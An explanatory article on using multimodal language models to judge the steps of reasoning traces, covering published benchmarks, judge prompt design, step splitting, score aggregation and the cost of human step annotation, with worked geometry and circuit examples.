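# Multimodal Models as Judges of Reasoning Traces, and the Cost Case for Replacing Human Annotators

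## Reasoning traces and the move to model judges

A multimodal language model (MLLM) takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text. Given a problem with a picture, such as a geometry exercise or a chart, it usually writes out its working before answering, and this working is its reasoning trace. *MMLU-Reason* (Tie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the intermediate "thinking" that newer models produce. Some companies hide this text from users, so *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had to ask GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write their steps in the visible reply, and judged those steps as an approximation of the traces.

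Researchers read traces to find where a solution went wrong, and developers use verdicts on single steps to train better models. People used to supply these verdicts, but researchers now commonly give the problem and the trace to a second model and prompt it to mark the steps. The model that wrote the trace is the solver, and the model that marks it is the model judge.

### A right answer from a wrong step

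Take a triangle ABC. The text of the problem gives AC = 6 and BC = 8 and puts D at the midpoint of AB. The diagram adds a small square at C, the usual mark for a right angle, and a line from C to D. How long is CD? The right angle appears only in the picture, so the solver has to read the picture. Suppose it writes this:

| Step | What the solver writes | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The diagram marks a right angle at C, so AB = √(6² + 8²) = 10. | correct |
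| 2 | D is the midpoint of AB, so AD = 5. | correct |
| 3 | The diagram shows that triangle ADC is equilateral, so CD = AD. | incorrect |
| 4 | CD = 5. | (final answer) |

The answer is right, but the reasoning is wrong because triangle ADC has sides of 5, 5 and 6, so it is not equilateral. CD equals AD because the midpoint of the longest side of a right triangle is the same distance from all three corners, which the solver never mentions. The solver's reasoning would also make the angle at D 60 degrees, when it is actually about 74.

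A step is one unit of a trace, typically one inference or one reading of the image. A step label usually marks the step as correct, incorrect or neutral. Neutral is for a line that asserts nothing, such as "now find CD". Step 4 is hard to label because it is a true statement that rests on a false one. *MM-MATH* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2024) avoids that problem by looking only for the first error, on the view that later mistakes tend to follow from it. In one of its examples, which is similar to the triangle above, a model concluded that AD = AB from the fact that D is the midpoint of AB. *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues for labelling every step, because a long trace often contains several unrelated errors.

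Outcome evaluation checks only the final answer, which it does cheaply and accurately. Sun and colleagues compared answers automatically, by numerical tolerance or by simplifying formulas, and found 13 mistakes when they checked 500 of the results by hand. Process evaluation judges the steps, so it can distinguish the trace above from a sound solution, while outcome evaluation gives both full marks. Outcome evaluation therefore overstates the ability of a solver that often reaches correct answers through unsound steps.

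*MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the output of GPT-4V, OpenAI's early image-reading model, by whether the answer and the reasoning were right. On the version of the problems that puts the most information into words, GPT-4V answered 54.7 percent correctly. The paper reports a figure of 15.3 percent for correct answers with partly or wholly incorrect reasoning. If that is a share of all the problems, as the breakdown suggests, more than a quarter of the correct answers came with faulty reasoning. GPT-4V also did the marking, so this estimate of how far outcome evaluation overrates a solver depends on how accurately GPT-4V judges reasoning.

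More recent work supports this. *MM-THEBench* covers 14 newer models, and Huang and colleagues found that misperceptions of the image were the most common kind of error in their traces and rarely led to a wrong answer. If that holds generally, checking only the answer is worst at catching the errors specific to problems with pictures, like the equilateral triangle in step 3. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) gives one example, a "lucky guess" that receives full credit on answer-only benchmarks, although its steps matched the reference steps with an F1 score of only 0.15, where 1 would be a complete match.

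Outcome evaluation can also underrate a solver, because one slip near the end of a long solution loses all the credit for the good steps before it. In *MathVerse*, GPT-4V scored 39.4 overall when only answers counted and 54.4 when the steps counted too. Process evaluation can therefore correct scores that are too low as well as scores that are too high.

### From judging answers to judging steps

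Model judging started with whole responses. Researchers were already prompting text-only language models to grade text, under the name LLM-as-a-judge, when Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, asked whether the method carries over to material with images. They gathered 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction from 14 datasets, which ranged from photo captions to charts and mathematics, and had six models write about 17,000 responses. Eleven models then acted as judges in three settings:

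- Scoring: the judge gives a single response a mark from 1 to 5.
- Pairwise comparison: the judge picks the better of two responses, or declares a tie.
- Batch ranking: the judge puts several responses in order of quality.

Six of the authors did the same work independently. They were told to ignore each response's length and position, and their judgments served as the standard.

GPT-4V was the best of the eleven judges, but its performance varied with the setting. In pairwise comparison it came close to the human annotators, with an agreement of 0.773 out of 1 when ties were not allowed and 0.636 when they were. Its scores on a scale of 1 to 5 had a correlation of only 0.490 with theirs. The correlation for Google's Gemini was 0.304, largely because it gave nearly everything a 4. In batch ranking, the distance between GPT-4V's orderings and the human ones was 0.361, where 0 means the same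 order.

Chen and colleagues also asked annotators to accept or reject each of the judges' verdicts. The annotators accepted 79.3 percent of GPT-4V's pairwise verdicts across ten datasets, but only 61.8 percent in mathematics, the lowest of the ten. The researchers concluded that biases, hallucinations and inconsistency still kept these models from replacing human evaluators.

GPT-4V and its figures are long out of date, but the contrast between scoring and comparison may still hold for newer models. Researchers later had judges label individual reasoning steps. This task is closer to scoring out of five, which GPT-4V did poorly, than to comparison, because the judge has no other step to compare against unless someone supplies a correct solution.

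They went on to it almost at once. People had already labelled steps in bulk for text-only mathematics, notably in the PRM800K dataset, but in multimodal work models took up the job early. In *MathVerse*, Zhang and colleagues used text-only GPT-4 to pull the key steps out of a trace. They withheld the question, so that GPT-4 would not start solving the problem itself. Then they gave GPT-4V the steps, the question, the diagram and the correct answer, and asked it to mark each step 1 or 0. The final score weights the steps more heavily than the answer:

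score = 0.7 × (average mark of the steps) + 0.3 × (mark of the answer)

The triangle trace has two good steps out of three and a correct answer, so this rule gives it a score of 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3, or about 0.77, compared with 1 under outcome evaluation.

Other teams set the task differently. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4V to compare a trace with a reference solution, find the first error and classify it as a misread diagram, faulty reasoning, a miscalculation or a misread condition in the text. *OlympicArena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite both the trace and the reference solution as lists of steps, and GPT-4V to score each step of the trace between 0 and 1. *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to check which of the necessary steps listed by annotators appeared in the trace, and then whether each step in the trace was correct.

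Jiang and colleagues also noted that earlier evaluations had often given the judge only the final answer to work from, and that many visual problems were too hard for the judge to solve. It is unreasonable to have a model grade the reasoning on a problem it cannot solve, so they gave the judge annotated steps. This helps, but it requires human work, because someone has to write or check the steps for every problem.

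The early record of step judging in multimodal work comes mostly from problems that many people could have marked. *MM-MATH* consists of middle-school exercises. Zhang and colleagues kept *MathVerse* to high-school level, and Jiang and colleagues left out questions that call for specialized knowledge. *OlympicArena* is the exception, with 11,163 problems from science and mathematics olympiads, but its process evaluation used a sample of 96. *OlympicArena* reports 83 percent agreement between some of the judge's output and human annotation.

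In March 2025, Ai and colleagues called prompting multimodal models to act as process judges "a common practice", citing *MM-MATH*, *OlympicArena* and *MathVerse*. They added that the reliability of such judges "is rarely scrutinized", which seems fair. *OlympicArena* did include a check, but an agreement rate on some samples is weak evidence that a judge is reliable.

### Why researchers use a model

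The most common reason given for replacing human annotators is cost, followed by speed. Ai and colleagues call human evaluation "laborious and costly", and other papers in this line say something similar. *MMRefine* (2025), a benchmark of how well models correct flawed solutions, reports that a human evaluation by someone with university-level mathematics takes over eight hours, and that GPT-4o needs far less time. The same passage reports that GPT-4o agreed with human judgments 72 percent of the time and calls its judgments reliable. That is generous, since more than one verdict in four differed from the human one, though the paper fairly notes that people also make mistakes when marking complex reasoning.

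Another argument for model judges is the length of the traces. The solutions that Ai and colleagues collected average 20.8 steps, and the longest has 470. They argue that as models improve, the models' long and intricate working gets harder for people to follow. Huang and colleagues, whose traces often run to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), consider step-by-step annotation by hand impractical at scale. A larger budget would not fully solve this problem, because an annotator who is tired by step 300 does worse work regardless of pay.

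The last common reason is repeatability. For *MM-THEBench*, Huang and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B, an open model, so that anyone could rerun the evaluation on their own machines without depending on a company's service. The model reads only text, but they judged this enough because it compares each trace with reference steps already in words. Ai and colleagues complain that most judges in use were proprietary, which made them prohibitively expensive and their results hard to reproduce. A model judge can therefore cost less than human annotators and still be expensive.

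Early judges did badly on repeatability. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4V six times on the same material and counted a case as consistent if more than half of the runs gave the same result. By that lenient standard, 61.1 percent of its scores and 41.8 percent of its rankings were consistent.

Judges have improved a great deal since then, and newer models have continued to fill the role through 2026. *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests reasoning over receipts, forms, charts and other images full of text. A model judge scores the reasoning separately, because answer accuracy alone cannot show whether a solver reasoned in the way the question called for. The judge, GPT-5.4, receives the image, the question, reference steps and the trace without its final answer. It returns four yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether the image supports the key claims. On a rerun, 3.1 percent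 of the verdicts changed, a much better record than GPT-4V's. Three PhD annotators also rated 300 traces, and the judge closely matched their majority view. Even so, the benchmark ranks models by answer accuracy, which does not depend on the judge, and treats the judge's score as a diagnostic.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies model judges to more interpretive traces: rationales for why an image does or does not persuade. GPT-5 judges whether a rationale agrees with the solver's final decision, and GPT-6-astra judges whether the image supports the rationale's claims. Lee, Kim and colleagues validated both uses against human annotations. They looked beyond the solvers' answers because solvers that predicted persuasiveness better did not necessarily give more faithful rationales.

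Shih, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, say that human annotation and fixed benchmarks are often time-consuming and inconsistent. They use Gemini 3 Pro to score answers and justifications from 0 to 5 on 280 samples of text, audio, images and video, and they report strong alignment with three human annotators. They compare average scores, which do not always match closely. For one solver's work on video, the judge's average was 4.54, while the three annotators' averages ranged from 3.70 to 4.20, even though the paper describes the judge as slightly stricter than people.

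### What the savings leave open

These reasons for replacing human annotators don't show that a substitute works, because they could all be true of a bad judge. A program that labels every step "correct" would cost almost nothing, finish at once, handle traces of any length and give the same verdict every time. In the collection that Ai and colleagues built, experts found 21.6 percent of steps to be wrong, so the program would agree with the experts on about 78 percent of the labels without catching a single error.

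Replacing an hour of a physicist's time saves far more than replacing a minute of a student's, so the financial case for a model judge is strongest on problems that only an expert can mark. Those problems are also more likely to exceed the judge's ability, and fewer people can notice when they do. The worry that Jiang and colleagues raised about GPT-4o applies to fewer problems now, since current models can solve much that GPT-4o could not. Only testing can show how many fewer, and solving a problem is a different skill from finding the bad step in someone else's solution.

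## How to set up a model judge for a reasoning trace

A model judge consists of a prompt and code that splits the trace into steps, sends them to the model, and turns the reply into labels and a score. Mistakes at any of these stages are easy to miss because the reply looks like a tidy list of verdicts whether or not something went wrong.

Ai and colleagues published their prompt in full, and it is a good one to start from, since it asks for a verdict on every step and works across several sciences. An invented physics problem will serve to try it out. A 12-volt battery powers a 6-ohm and a 3-ohm resistor, and the problem asks how much energy the battery delivers in one minute. Only the diagram shows how the wires run. It has the resistors in parallel, so each gets the full 12 volts, and their combined resistance is 2 ohms. The battery therefore delivers 12²/2 = 72 joules a second, or 4,320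 joules in the minute. Suppose a solver writes this:

1. The diagram shows the two resistors in series.
2. The total resistance is 6 + 3 = 9 ohms.
3. The current is the voltage divided by the total resistance.
4. The current is 12/9 = 1.33 amperes.
5. The energy is voltage × current × time = 12 × 1.33 × 1 = 16 joules.

The solver makes two unrelated mistakes. It misreads the diagram in step 1, and in step 5 it enters the time as 1 minute when the formula needs 60 seconds. The arithmetic in steps 2 and 4 is correct but relies on the misread diagram.

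### Splitting the trace

Few solvers number their steps this neatly, so the first task is to split the text into steps. The simplest rule is to treat each sentence as one step, as *MiCEval* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2024) does in its set of 903 traces with human labels on each step. This rule needs no model and doesn't change the wording. But a sentence like "the resistors are in series, so the total is 9 ohms" gets a single label even though it contains both a reading of the image and an inference. *MiCEval* handles this by sorting steps into descriptions of the image, reasoning, and a mixture of both.

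Other teams prompt a model to do the splitting. Ai and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a text-only model, and told it not to modify the text. It sometimes changed the text anyway, and they split those solutions again by hand. A few lines of code can catch this failure by joining the pieces and checking that the result matches the original in everything but spacing.

Traces from newer models are harder to split into steps because they ramble and double back. For *MM-THEBench*, Huang and colleagues had their judge, Qwen3-32B, start a new step at each new action, inference, perception or reflection, and attach remarks like "Let me think" to the step that follows. When a trace was too long for the model to read at once, they first split it at words such as "Wait". They also kept the solver's abandoned mistakes as steps. In the example in their prompt, a solver blames a virus for the yellow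 spots on a clover leaf, then changes its mind and blames a lack of nutrients. Anyone who labels these steps needs a rule for false claims that the solver later withdraws, like the one about the virus. A sensible rule is to label the claim incorrect and add a note that the solver corrected it, so that solvers that catch their own mistakes can be distinguished from those that don't.

A riskier method is to have a model extract the steps, which in practice means rewriting them. In *MME-Emotion*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how well models recognize emotions in short video clips and explain what they saw. GPT-4.1 extracted the key steps from each answer, and GPT-4o rated them. They withheld the question and video from GPT-4.1 so that neither could influence which steps it picked. That is a fair reason to divide the work, and a text-only model is enough for the extraction.

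The example in the extraction prompt shows how extraction can distort an answer. The original answer describes an elderly man in a green shirt, outdoors at night, with slightly furrowed brows and eyes that scan another person. The extracted version opens with "Observe the setting and characters in the video", which is an instruction and can't be true or false. It also mentions "downturned eyes", which the original answer does not. If GPT-4.1 follows this example, many of the solver's checkable claims will be gone before GPT-4o scores the steps. GPT-4o was also told to fail a step only if it clearly contradicted the clip, and a step as vague as this one doesn't contradict anything. Five experts scored 373 steps and agreed closely with GPT-4o, but they seem to have scored the extracted steps too. If so, their agreement shows that GPT-4o scored the extracted steps accurately, but not whether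 those steps matched what the solver wrote.

### What the judge sees

In the setup that Ai and colleagues used, the judge gets the problem with its images, the correct final answer and the solution to be marked, split into steps, but no reference solution. Before marking anything, it has to solve the problem itself, using the answer as a hint, and check that its reasoning reaches that answer. This can catch the judge's own mistakes. If the judge also took the resistors to be in series, it would get 960 joules instead of 4,320, which would give it a reason to recheck the diagram.

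Ai and colleagues found that judges they had trained for the task did better when they solved the problem first. This is only indirect evidence that solving first helps a model that is prompted but not trained to judge. A weak judge may also adjust its own solution to reach the known answer, then mark the solver against that solution.

A reference solution gives the judge steps to check the trace against. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on their benchmark of text-heavy images with and without reference steps, and compared its process scores with human ratings. The correlation was 0.934 with the reference steps and 0.822 without them. A rerun with the reference steps gave 0.896, so the judge's inconsistency between runs may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

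The text-only judge in *MM-THEBench* uses reference steps in place of the image. It takes one reference step at a time, searches all the solver's steps for the closest one, and returns a full match, a partial match or a mismatch. A reference step that has the resistors in parallel would be enough to show that step 1 of the circuit solution is wrong.

However, the method checks only what the reference covers. If the solver adds that the diagram shows a meter reading 2 amperes, a judge without the diagram can't tell whether there is a meter. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future work use a panel in which a text-only model judges the reasoning and two multimodal models judge the perception.

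Matching also provides little information about the unmatched steps. Among solvers with visible reasoning, only 17 to 26 percent of steps counted as both correct and relevant to the reference, which has about four steps per question. Many of the rest were redundant. An unmatched step may be false, repetitive, or part of another route to the answer, so these figures are not error rates.

Unlike Ai and colleagues, Li and colleagues withhold both the correct answer and the solver's answer from the judge. They do this to keep the judge from approving the reasoning merely because the answer is right, or failing it because the answer is wrong. This matters for traces like the triangle solution, where the answer is correct but the equilateral triangle is imaginary.

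It is hard to separate the reasoning completely from the final answer. In one of the benchmark's examples, the task is to find a hidden discount on a shop receipt. The last reference step ends with the correct figure, $2.82, and the solver's last line of working ends with $3.32. Deleting the final-answer line leaves both figures in place, so the judge can still compare them. The method therefore depends partly on the judge following an instruction to ignore whether the answer is right.

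Hiding the answer from the judge seems better when the judge has a good reference or can solve the problem easily. On a hard problem with no reference, showing it is probably worth the risk of bias, because otherwise the judge cannot detect that its own solution is wrong.

GPT-4o could not take in every kind of input at once, so *MME-Emotion* used an audio model, Qwen2-Audio, to describe the soundtrack in words. The prompt gives Qwen2-Audio the correct emotion and asks which features of the voice reflect it. A model asked for signs of anger will probably find some. The judge then treats the description as ground truth, so its evidence may be biased towards the correct label. Leaving the emotion out of the prompt and asking only for a description of the voice would avoid this.

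### The prompt and the form of the verdict

For each step, Ai and colleagues have the judge return the full text of the step, a 1 or a 0, an error category if the step is wrong, and a brief explanation. The judge should consider only scientific, logical and mathematical correctness and ignore wording, formatting and order of presentation. The prompt defines seven categories:

- Numerical calculation: wrong arithmetic.
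- Symbolic calculation: a slip in algebra, such as a bad expansion or factoring.
- Visual interpretation: a misread figure, graph or spatial relationship.
- Reasoning: an invalid inference or a gap in the logic.
- Knowledge: a wrong or misapplied concept, formula or theorem.
- Question understanding: a misread or misapplied condition in the problem.
- No solution provided: a refusal, endless repetition or an unfinished reply.

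For the circuit, a good judge would return something like the middle columns of this table. The last column is for a judge that is given only the text of the problem and the solution, without the image or the correct answer.

| Step | Label | Category | Explanation | Label from the words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Visual interpretation | The diagram shows the resistors in parallel. | 1 |
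| 2 | 0 | Unclear | The total resistance is 2 ohms. | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | | | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | Unclear | The current is 6 amperes. | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | Knowledge | The formula needs the time in seconds. | 0 |

Without the image, the judge has no reason to fail step 1. Steps 2 to 4 follow from step 1, so the judge passes them too and catches only the missing conversion to seconds. The solution gets four marks out of five instead of one.

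If the same judge has the correct answer, it can work backwards to how the resistors are connected. An answer of 4,320 joules in a minute means 72 joules a second, which requires 2 ohms at 12 volts. Resistors of 6 and 3 ohms give 2 ohms only in parallel. This works because two resistors can be connected in only two ways. When a trace misreads a graph or molecule, the correct answer usually fits too many possibilities for the judge to work out what the picture shows.

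The format allows only 1 or 0, so the judge has no label for a step it can't check. A third label, "cannot tell", would help, particularly where images are blurred or missing. The format also has no neutral label, so a line that asserts nothing has to be marked correct.

The explanation is worth the extra words because it makes the score easier to check. If the judge gives step 1 a 0 and adds that the resistors are in parallel, a person can check the diagram in seconds instead of having to work out the reason for the score.

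#### Why the judge looks for every error

Ai and colleagues ask for every error because a judge that stopped at the first one would report the misread diagram and miss the mistake about time in step 5. Some of the solutions they collected contain five different types of error.

Counting only first errors would also tend to make solvers look worse at reading images, and better at reasoning, than they are. In their collection, visual errors most often first appear around step 3, while reasoning errors become more frequent later. Anyone who wants to know what to fix in a solver therefore needs the later errors too.

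Stopping the judge at the first error, as *MM-MATH* does, keeps its reply short and avoids having to decide how to label steps that depend on an earlier mistake.

#### Judging the trace as a whole

Li and colleagues ask their judge four yes-or-no questions about the whole trace: whether the image supports the key claims, whether the trace uses the kind of reasoning the problem calls for, whether it includes the necessary steps, and whether it avoids inventing anything. This suits traces that are hard to split up, and it requires only four verdicts however long the trace is.

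It can also let a local mistake through. In the receipt example, the solver counted a coupon as $1.00 where the reference has $1.50, and this alone made the final figure wrong. The judge still gave full marks on all four questions. Li and colleagues use the case to show that a sound process can lead to a wrong answer. That reasonably describes the solver's plan, but misreading a coupon is also an error in the process, and a judge labelling each step would have had somewhere to record it.

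Zhou and colleagues go into more detail than either. They grade an image description as fully correct, partly correct or unsupported, and also grade its relevance. For a reasoning step, they ask whether it follows logically, whether it bears on the question and whether it adds anything new. These labels distinguish a false step from a useless one, which a single 1 or 0 can't do, but they also require more labeling per step and create more borderline cases.

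#### Valid steps that the judge does not expect

Ai and colleagues report that judges have trouble with unconventional steps. Another solver might skip the circuit's total resistance, find the power in each resistor separately (144/6 = 24 watts and 144/3 = 48 watts), and add them to get 72 watts. This method is correct and arguably neater, but a judge that has just solved the problem using the total resistance may mark the first line wrong because it looks unfamiliar. A judge that matches steps to a reference may find the expected ones missing.

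The prompt that Li and colleagues wrote partly guards against this problem by having the judge credit steps that the solver has compressed, merged, reordered or paraphrased, and treat the reference as an outline rather than a script. This gives less protection to a solver who takes a different approach than to one who only words the same approach differently. A stricter safeguard would allow the judge to fail a step only if it can name something false in that step. The judge could then no longer give a 0 just because a step differs from the reference, and a person or a second model could check the explanations for verdicts given on that basis.

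### Errors carried forward

Steps 2 and 4 of the circuit solution have "unclear" in the category column because none of the seven types fits them. The arithmetic is right, and the solver applies the rule for resistors in series correctly, but the resistors aren't in series.

The prompt has no explicit rule for such steps. It includes an instruction to overlook differences of style as long as "the reasoning and results are valid", which favours failing steps 2 and 4 because their results are false. Two judges, or two experts, could easily interpret this instruction differently.

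Zhou and colleagues have annotators also label a step incorrect if it follows from or refers to incorrect information in an earlier step. Under this rule, the circuit solution gets 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Judging whether each step is right given the steps before it would instead yield 0, 1, 1, 1, 0.

The argument for the alternative is that the solver made two mistakes, not four. A report of four errors would mislead someone diagnosing the solver's weaknesses, because two of them are in arithmetic that was correct. A misreading in the first line of a 40-step solution could also count dozens of times, while the same misreading near the end would count once.

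On the other hand, "the total resistance is 9 ohms" is false for this circuit. It would mislead a student, and a solver that continues from it will reach the right answer only by luck. If the labels are meant to show which lines of a solution people can rely on, labeling this line 1 is wrong.

It is better to label a step that inherits an error as incorrect and record which earlier step the error came from. In the circuit example, steps 2 and 4 would both point back to step 1. Step 5 inherits a wrong current but also adds a mistake about time, so it should count as an original error. The trace then has four false steps and two original errors, and a researcher can use whichever count suits the purpose. Recording the source requires one more field in the reply and one more sentence in the prompt.

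The judge also needs a rule for the opposite case, where a true conclusion rests on a false step, as CD = 5 did at the end of the triangle solution in the previous section. The rule in *MiCEval* would fail that conclusion because it follows from incorrect information, while a judge that checks only whether each statement is true would pass it.

The judge and the people who label the gold set, the sample used as the standard for the judge, have to follow the same rule. If they follow different rules, an expert might pass steps 2 and 4 while the judge fails them. They would then disagree on two of the five labels even though they agree about every fact of the circuit.

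### Reading the reply

The prompt requires a list in a fixed format with one entry per solution step, but models don't always follow these instructions. For example, the judge might merge steps 3 and 4 of the five-step circuit solution and return four verdicts. A program that matches verdicts to steps by position would then give step 4 the verdict meant for step 5 and leave step 5 without one, and the error would go unnoticed unless someone counted the verdicts.

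If the judge copies out each step, the program can realign misplaced verdicts by matching the text. But the reply is then longer than the trace itself, which is a problem when a solution has hundreds of steps. Numbering the steps, as Huang and colleagues do in *MM-THEBench*, is shorter, but numbers alone don't help if the judge gives a verdict for the wrong step. A reasonable compromise is to have the judge copy the first few words of each step along with its number. The program should also handle quotation marks and mathematical notation in the copied text, since either can break the list.

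Judging one step at a time also avoids miscounting. Zhou and colleagues give the model the image, the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and ask only about the current one. The number of verdicts then always matches the number of steps. However, a 20-step trace takes 20 calls, and each call includes the image again.

When Ai and colleagues prepared data for training judges, they discarded items whose step counts didn't match and items that were contradictory, such as a step marked wrong with no error type. This is fine for training data, which is plentiful. It is less safe when comparing solvers. The judge is more likely to miscount steps in a long trace, so discarding failures would disproportionately remove long solutions. It is better to run the judge again, pass the cases that still fail to a person, and report how many there were.

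The prompt also tells the judge to solve the problem first but add no text outside the required format. A model that reasons privately before it replies can do both, but a model without that ability may skip solving the problem. Letting it write out its working before the list fixes this, as long as the program ignores everything except the list.

### From step labels to a trace score

Many uses of a judge need one number per trace. There are four common ways to combine step scores s₁ to sₙ:

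- Mean: (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n
- Minimum: the lowest of the scores
- Product: s₁ × … × sₙ
- Geometric mean: the nth root of the product

If the judge labels each step 0 or 1, the last three all give 1 when every step is correct and 0 otherwise. They differ when the judge returns scores between 0 and 1, such as its confidence that a step is correct.

| Trace | Mean | Minimum | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
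| The circuit solution, labelled 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 steps, each scored 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 20 steps, 19 scored 1 and one scored 0.1 | 0.955 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.89 |

The mean shows how much of a trace is sound, but a single fatal error in a long trace barely lowers it. Padding also raises the mean. If the circuit solver added ten trivially true lines, its mean would rise from 0.2 to 0.73 with no improvement in the reasoning. The mean also depends on how finely the trace is divided into steps, so averages from different protocols aren't comparable.

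If each score is the probability that a step is correct, and the steps are independent, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole trace is correct. Steps are rarely independent, though, because errors carry forward. The product also penalizes length, as the second row of the table shows. The minimum doesn't penalize length and still drops when one step scores badly, but it depends entirely on the judge's lowest score, which may be wrong.

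Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean for scores. It corrects for length, but as the third row shows, a bad step barely lowers the result unless that step's score is close to zero. Their human labels follow a stricter rule, under which a trace is correct only if every step is correct, relevant and informative. On their harder questions, annotators found 76 percent of the image descriptions fully correct and 67 percent of the reasoning steps logically correct, but counted only 185 of the 457 traces, or 40 percent, as correct.

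A rule that fails a trace for any flagged step magnifies the judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly fails 5 percent of correct steps, independently of one another, a flawless 20-step trace passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Anyone who uses this rule on long traces should have the flagged steps checked again before failing the trace.

Some protocols then combine the step score with a score for the answer. *MathVerse* gives the steps a weight of 0.7, and *MME-Emotion* weights the two scores equally. The weights can change which model ranks higher. In *MME-Emotion*, HumanOmni usually named an emotion without giving any reasoning. It scored 36.0 for recognition and 0.3 for reasoning, for a combined score of 18.1. AffectGPT scored 11.9 for recognition and 50.6 for reasoning, for a combined score of 31.2. HumanOmni would rank higher if recognition had a weight above about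 0.68. The data don't favor any particular weight, so it seems wiser to report the two scores separately, as Li and colleagues do.

### Choosing between two traces

To pick the better of two solutions, a judge can score each separately and take the one with the higher score. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one of two answers to a question about magnets wrongly claims that facing north poles attract. A standard measure of how well a text fits an image gave the wrong answer 0.27 and the right one 0.26. Scores built from step verdicts were 0 for the wrong answer and 1 for the right one. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that score reasoning steps, includes a test of selecting the best of several solutions.

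The other way is to show the judge both traces and ask which is better. In the early work on model judges, GPT-4V came closest to people on comparison tasks. The judge doesn't have to decide how good is good enough, and any difference between the traces points to a step worth checking. If one solver has the resistors in series and the other has them in parallel, the judge can check the diagram to see how they are connected.

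However, comparing every pair of ten solutions takes 45 comparisons, while scoring each solution separately takes only ten scorings. A knockout tournament needs only nine comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best solution.

A preference also doesn't show whether either trace is good. Suppose two solvers misread the circuit as series, and only one converts the minute to seconds. That solver gets 960 joules and the other gets 16. The judge should prefer the first, but anyone who approved the solution based on that verdict would accept an answer that is too low by a factor of 4.5.

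## What step-by-step evaluation by people costs

Depending on who does the work and how long it takes, a human verdict on one step of a reasoning trace can cost five cents or more than twenty dollars. The cost of labelling a set of traces is:

cost = traces × (minutes per trace ÷ 60) × hourly pay × annotators per trace + training + review + re-annotation

"Annotators per trace" is the number of people who label each trace independently. Training covers everything before the first usable label, such as an entry test and practice on sample traces. Review means checking finished labels, and re-annotation means redoing those that fail.

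Suppose a physicist earns $100 an hour and needs ten minutes per trace. Each trace then costs $16.67 to label, and 1,000 traces cost $16,667, or $50,000 if three physicists label every trace. Training is a fixed cost, so a small gold set costs more per trace than a large one. If three physicists split the traces between them and each spends four hours learning the guidelines, training adds $1,200, which is 7 percent of the labelling cost for 1,000 traces and 72 percent for 100.

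### A test set for $1,443

*VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the labour and pay behind VisualProcessBench, its test set of 2,866 step-labelled solutions to problems with images. Thirteen people with at least a university degree worked on it for three days, at about $37 per person per day. The 39 person-days cost about $1,443, or 50 cents per solution and 5.4 cents for each of the 26,950 step labels.

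Each annotator labelled about 690 steps a day. In an eight-hour day, that is about 42 seconds per step, or 6.5 minutes per solution, including the time to read the problem and study the image. This is fast, since some of the problems come from university courses and mathematics competitions. Having the correct answer helped, as did only having to mark each step correct, incorrect or neutral, without explaining why.

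The full cost is higher than $1,443. The authors reviewed about 10 percent of the solutions themselves, which would take around 31 hours at the annotators' pace. They divided the set into ten parts and sent back any part in which they found errors. Redoing a whole part would cost about $144, and it is unclear whether the 39 person-days include this work. The annotators could also skip questions they did not understand. This probably improved the labels, but it removed the problems that need a more qualified, more expensive annotator, so the price of 50 cents per solution applies only to solutions that a graduate on this wage can follow.

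Even if these extras doubled the bill, it would still be under $3,000. A free and flawless judge would have saved Wang and colleagues $1,443 and some of their own time. University-educated labour at this wage is not expensive per label, so saving money is a weak reason to use a model judge for a test set of this size and difficulty.

Wang and colleagues also built a training set with about two million steps. At the same rate, human labels for it would have cost about $107,000 and taken the 13 annotators 223 working days. The team instead labelled the steps automatically, by having a model complete each solution 16 times from a given step and counting how often it reached the right answer.

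### More checking and more labels

Ai and colleagues recruited a smaller team of six people and asked more of it. Annotators needed expertise in the subject at undergraduate level or above, and had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. They studied a reference solution to each problem before marking anything, then recorded a verdict on each step and the type and cause of every error. The team annotated a random sample of solutions twice, redid those with large discrepancies, and met regularly to discuss hard cases.

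Ai and colleagues don't report hours or pay for annotating ProJudgeBench, but the figures from VisualProcessBench allow a rough estimate. ProJudgeBench has 50,118 step labels on 2,400 solutions. Five solvers' answers to each of 400 problems account for 2,000 of the solutions, and the other 400 appear to be the reference solutions, whose steps are automatically counted as correct. If all the solutions are about equally long, people judged about 42,000 steps, which would take 60 person-days at the pace of VisualProcessBench. Explaining more than 10,000 wrong steps, at a minute each, would add about 23 person-days.

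At $37 a day, 83 days of work cost about $3,100, before training, meetings and repeated work. At $100 an hour, they would cost about $66,000. Ai and colleagues describe human evaluation as "laborious and costly", which is fair at an expert's wage, but at the lower wage it is more laborious than costly.

The largest of these collections is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues built at OpenAI from text-only mathematics problems and described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It has 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. The researchers credit the data-labelling company Scale and its many labellers. To join the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75 percent of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers kept mixing in test questions after that and removed labellers whose performance fell too far.

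The researchers gave the labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. The labellers stopped at the first wrong step, which saves time on flawed solutions.

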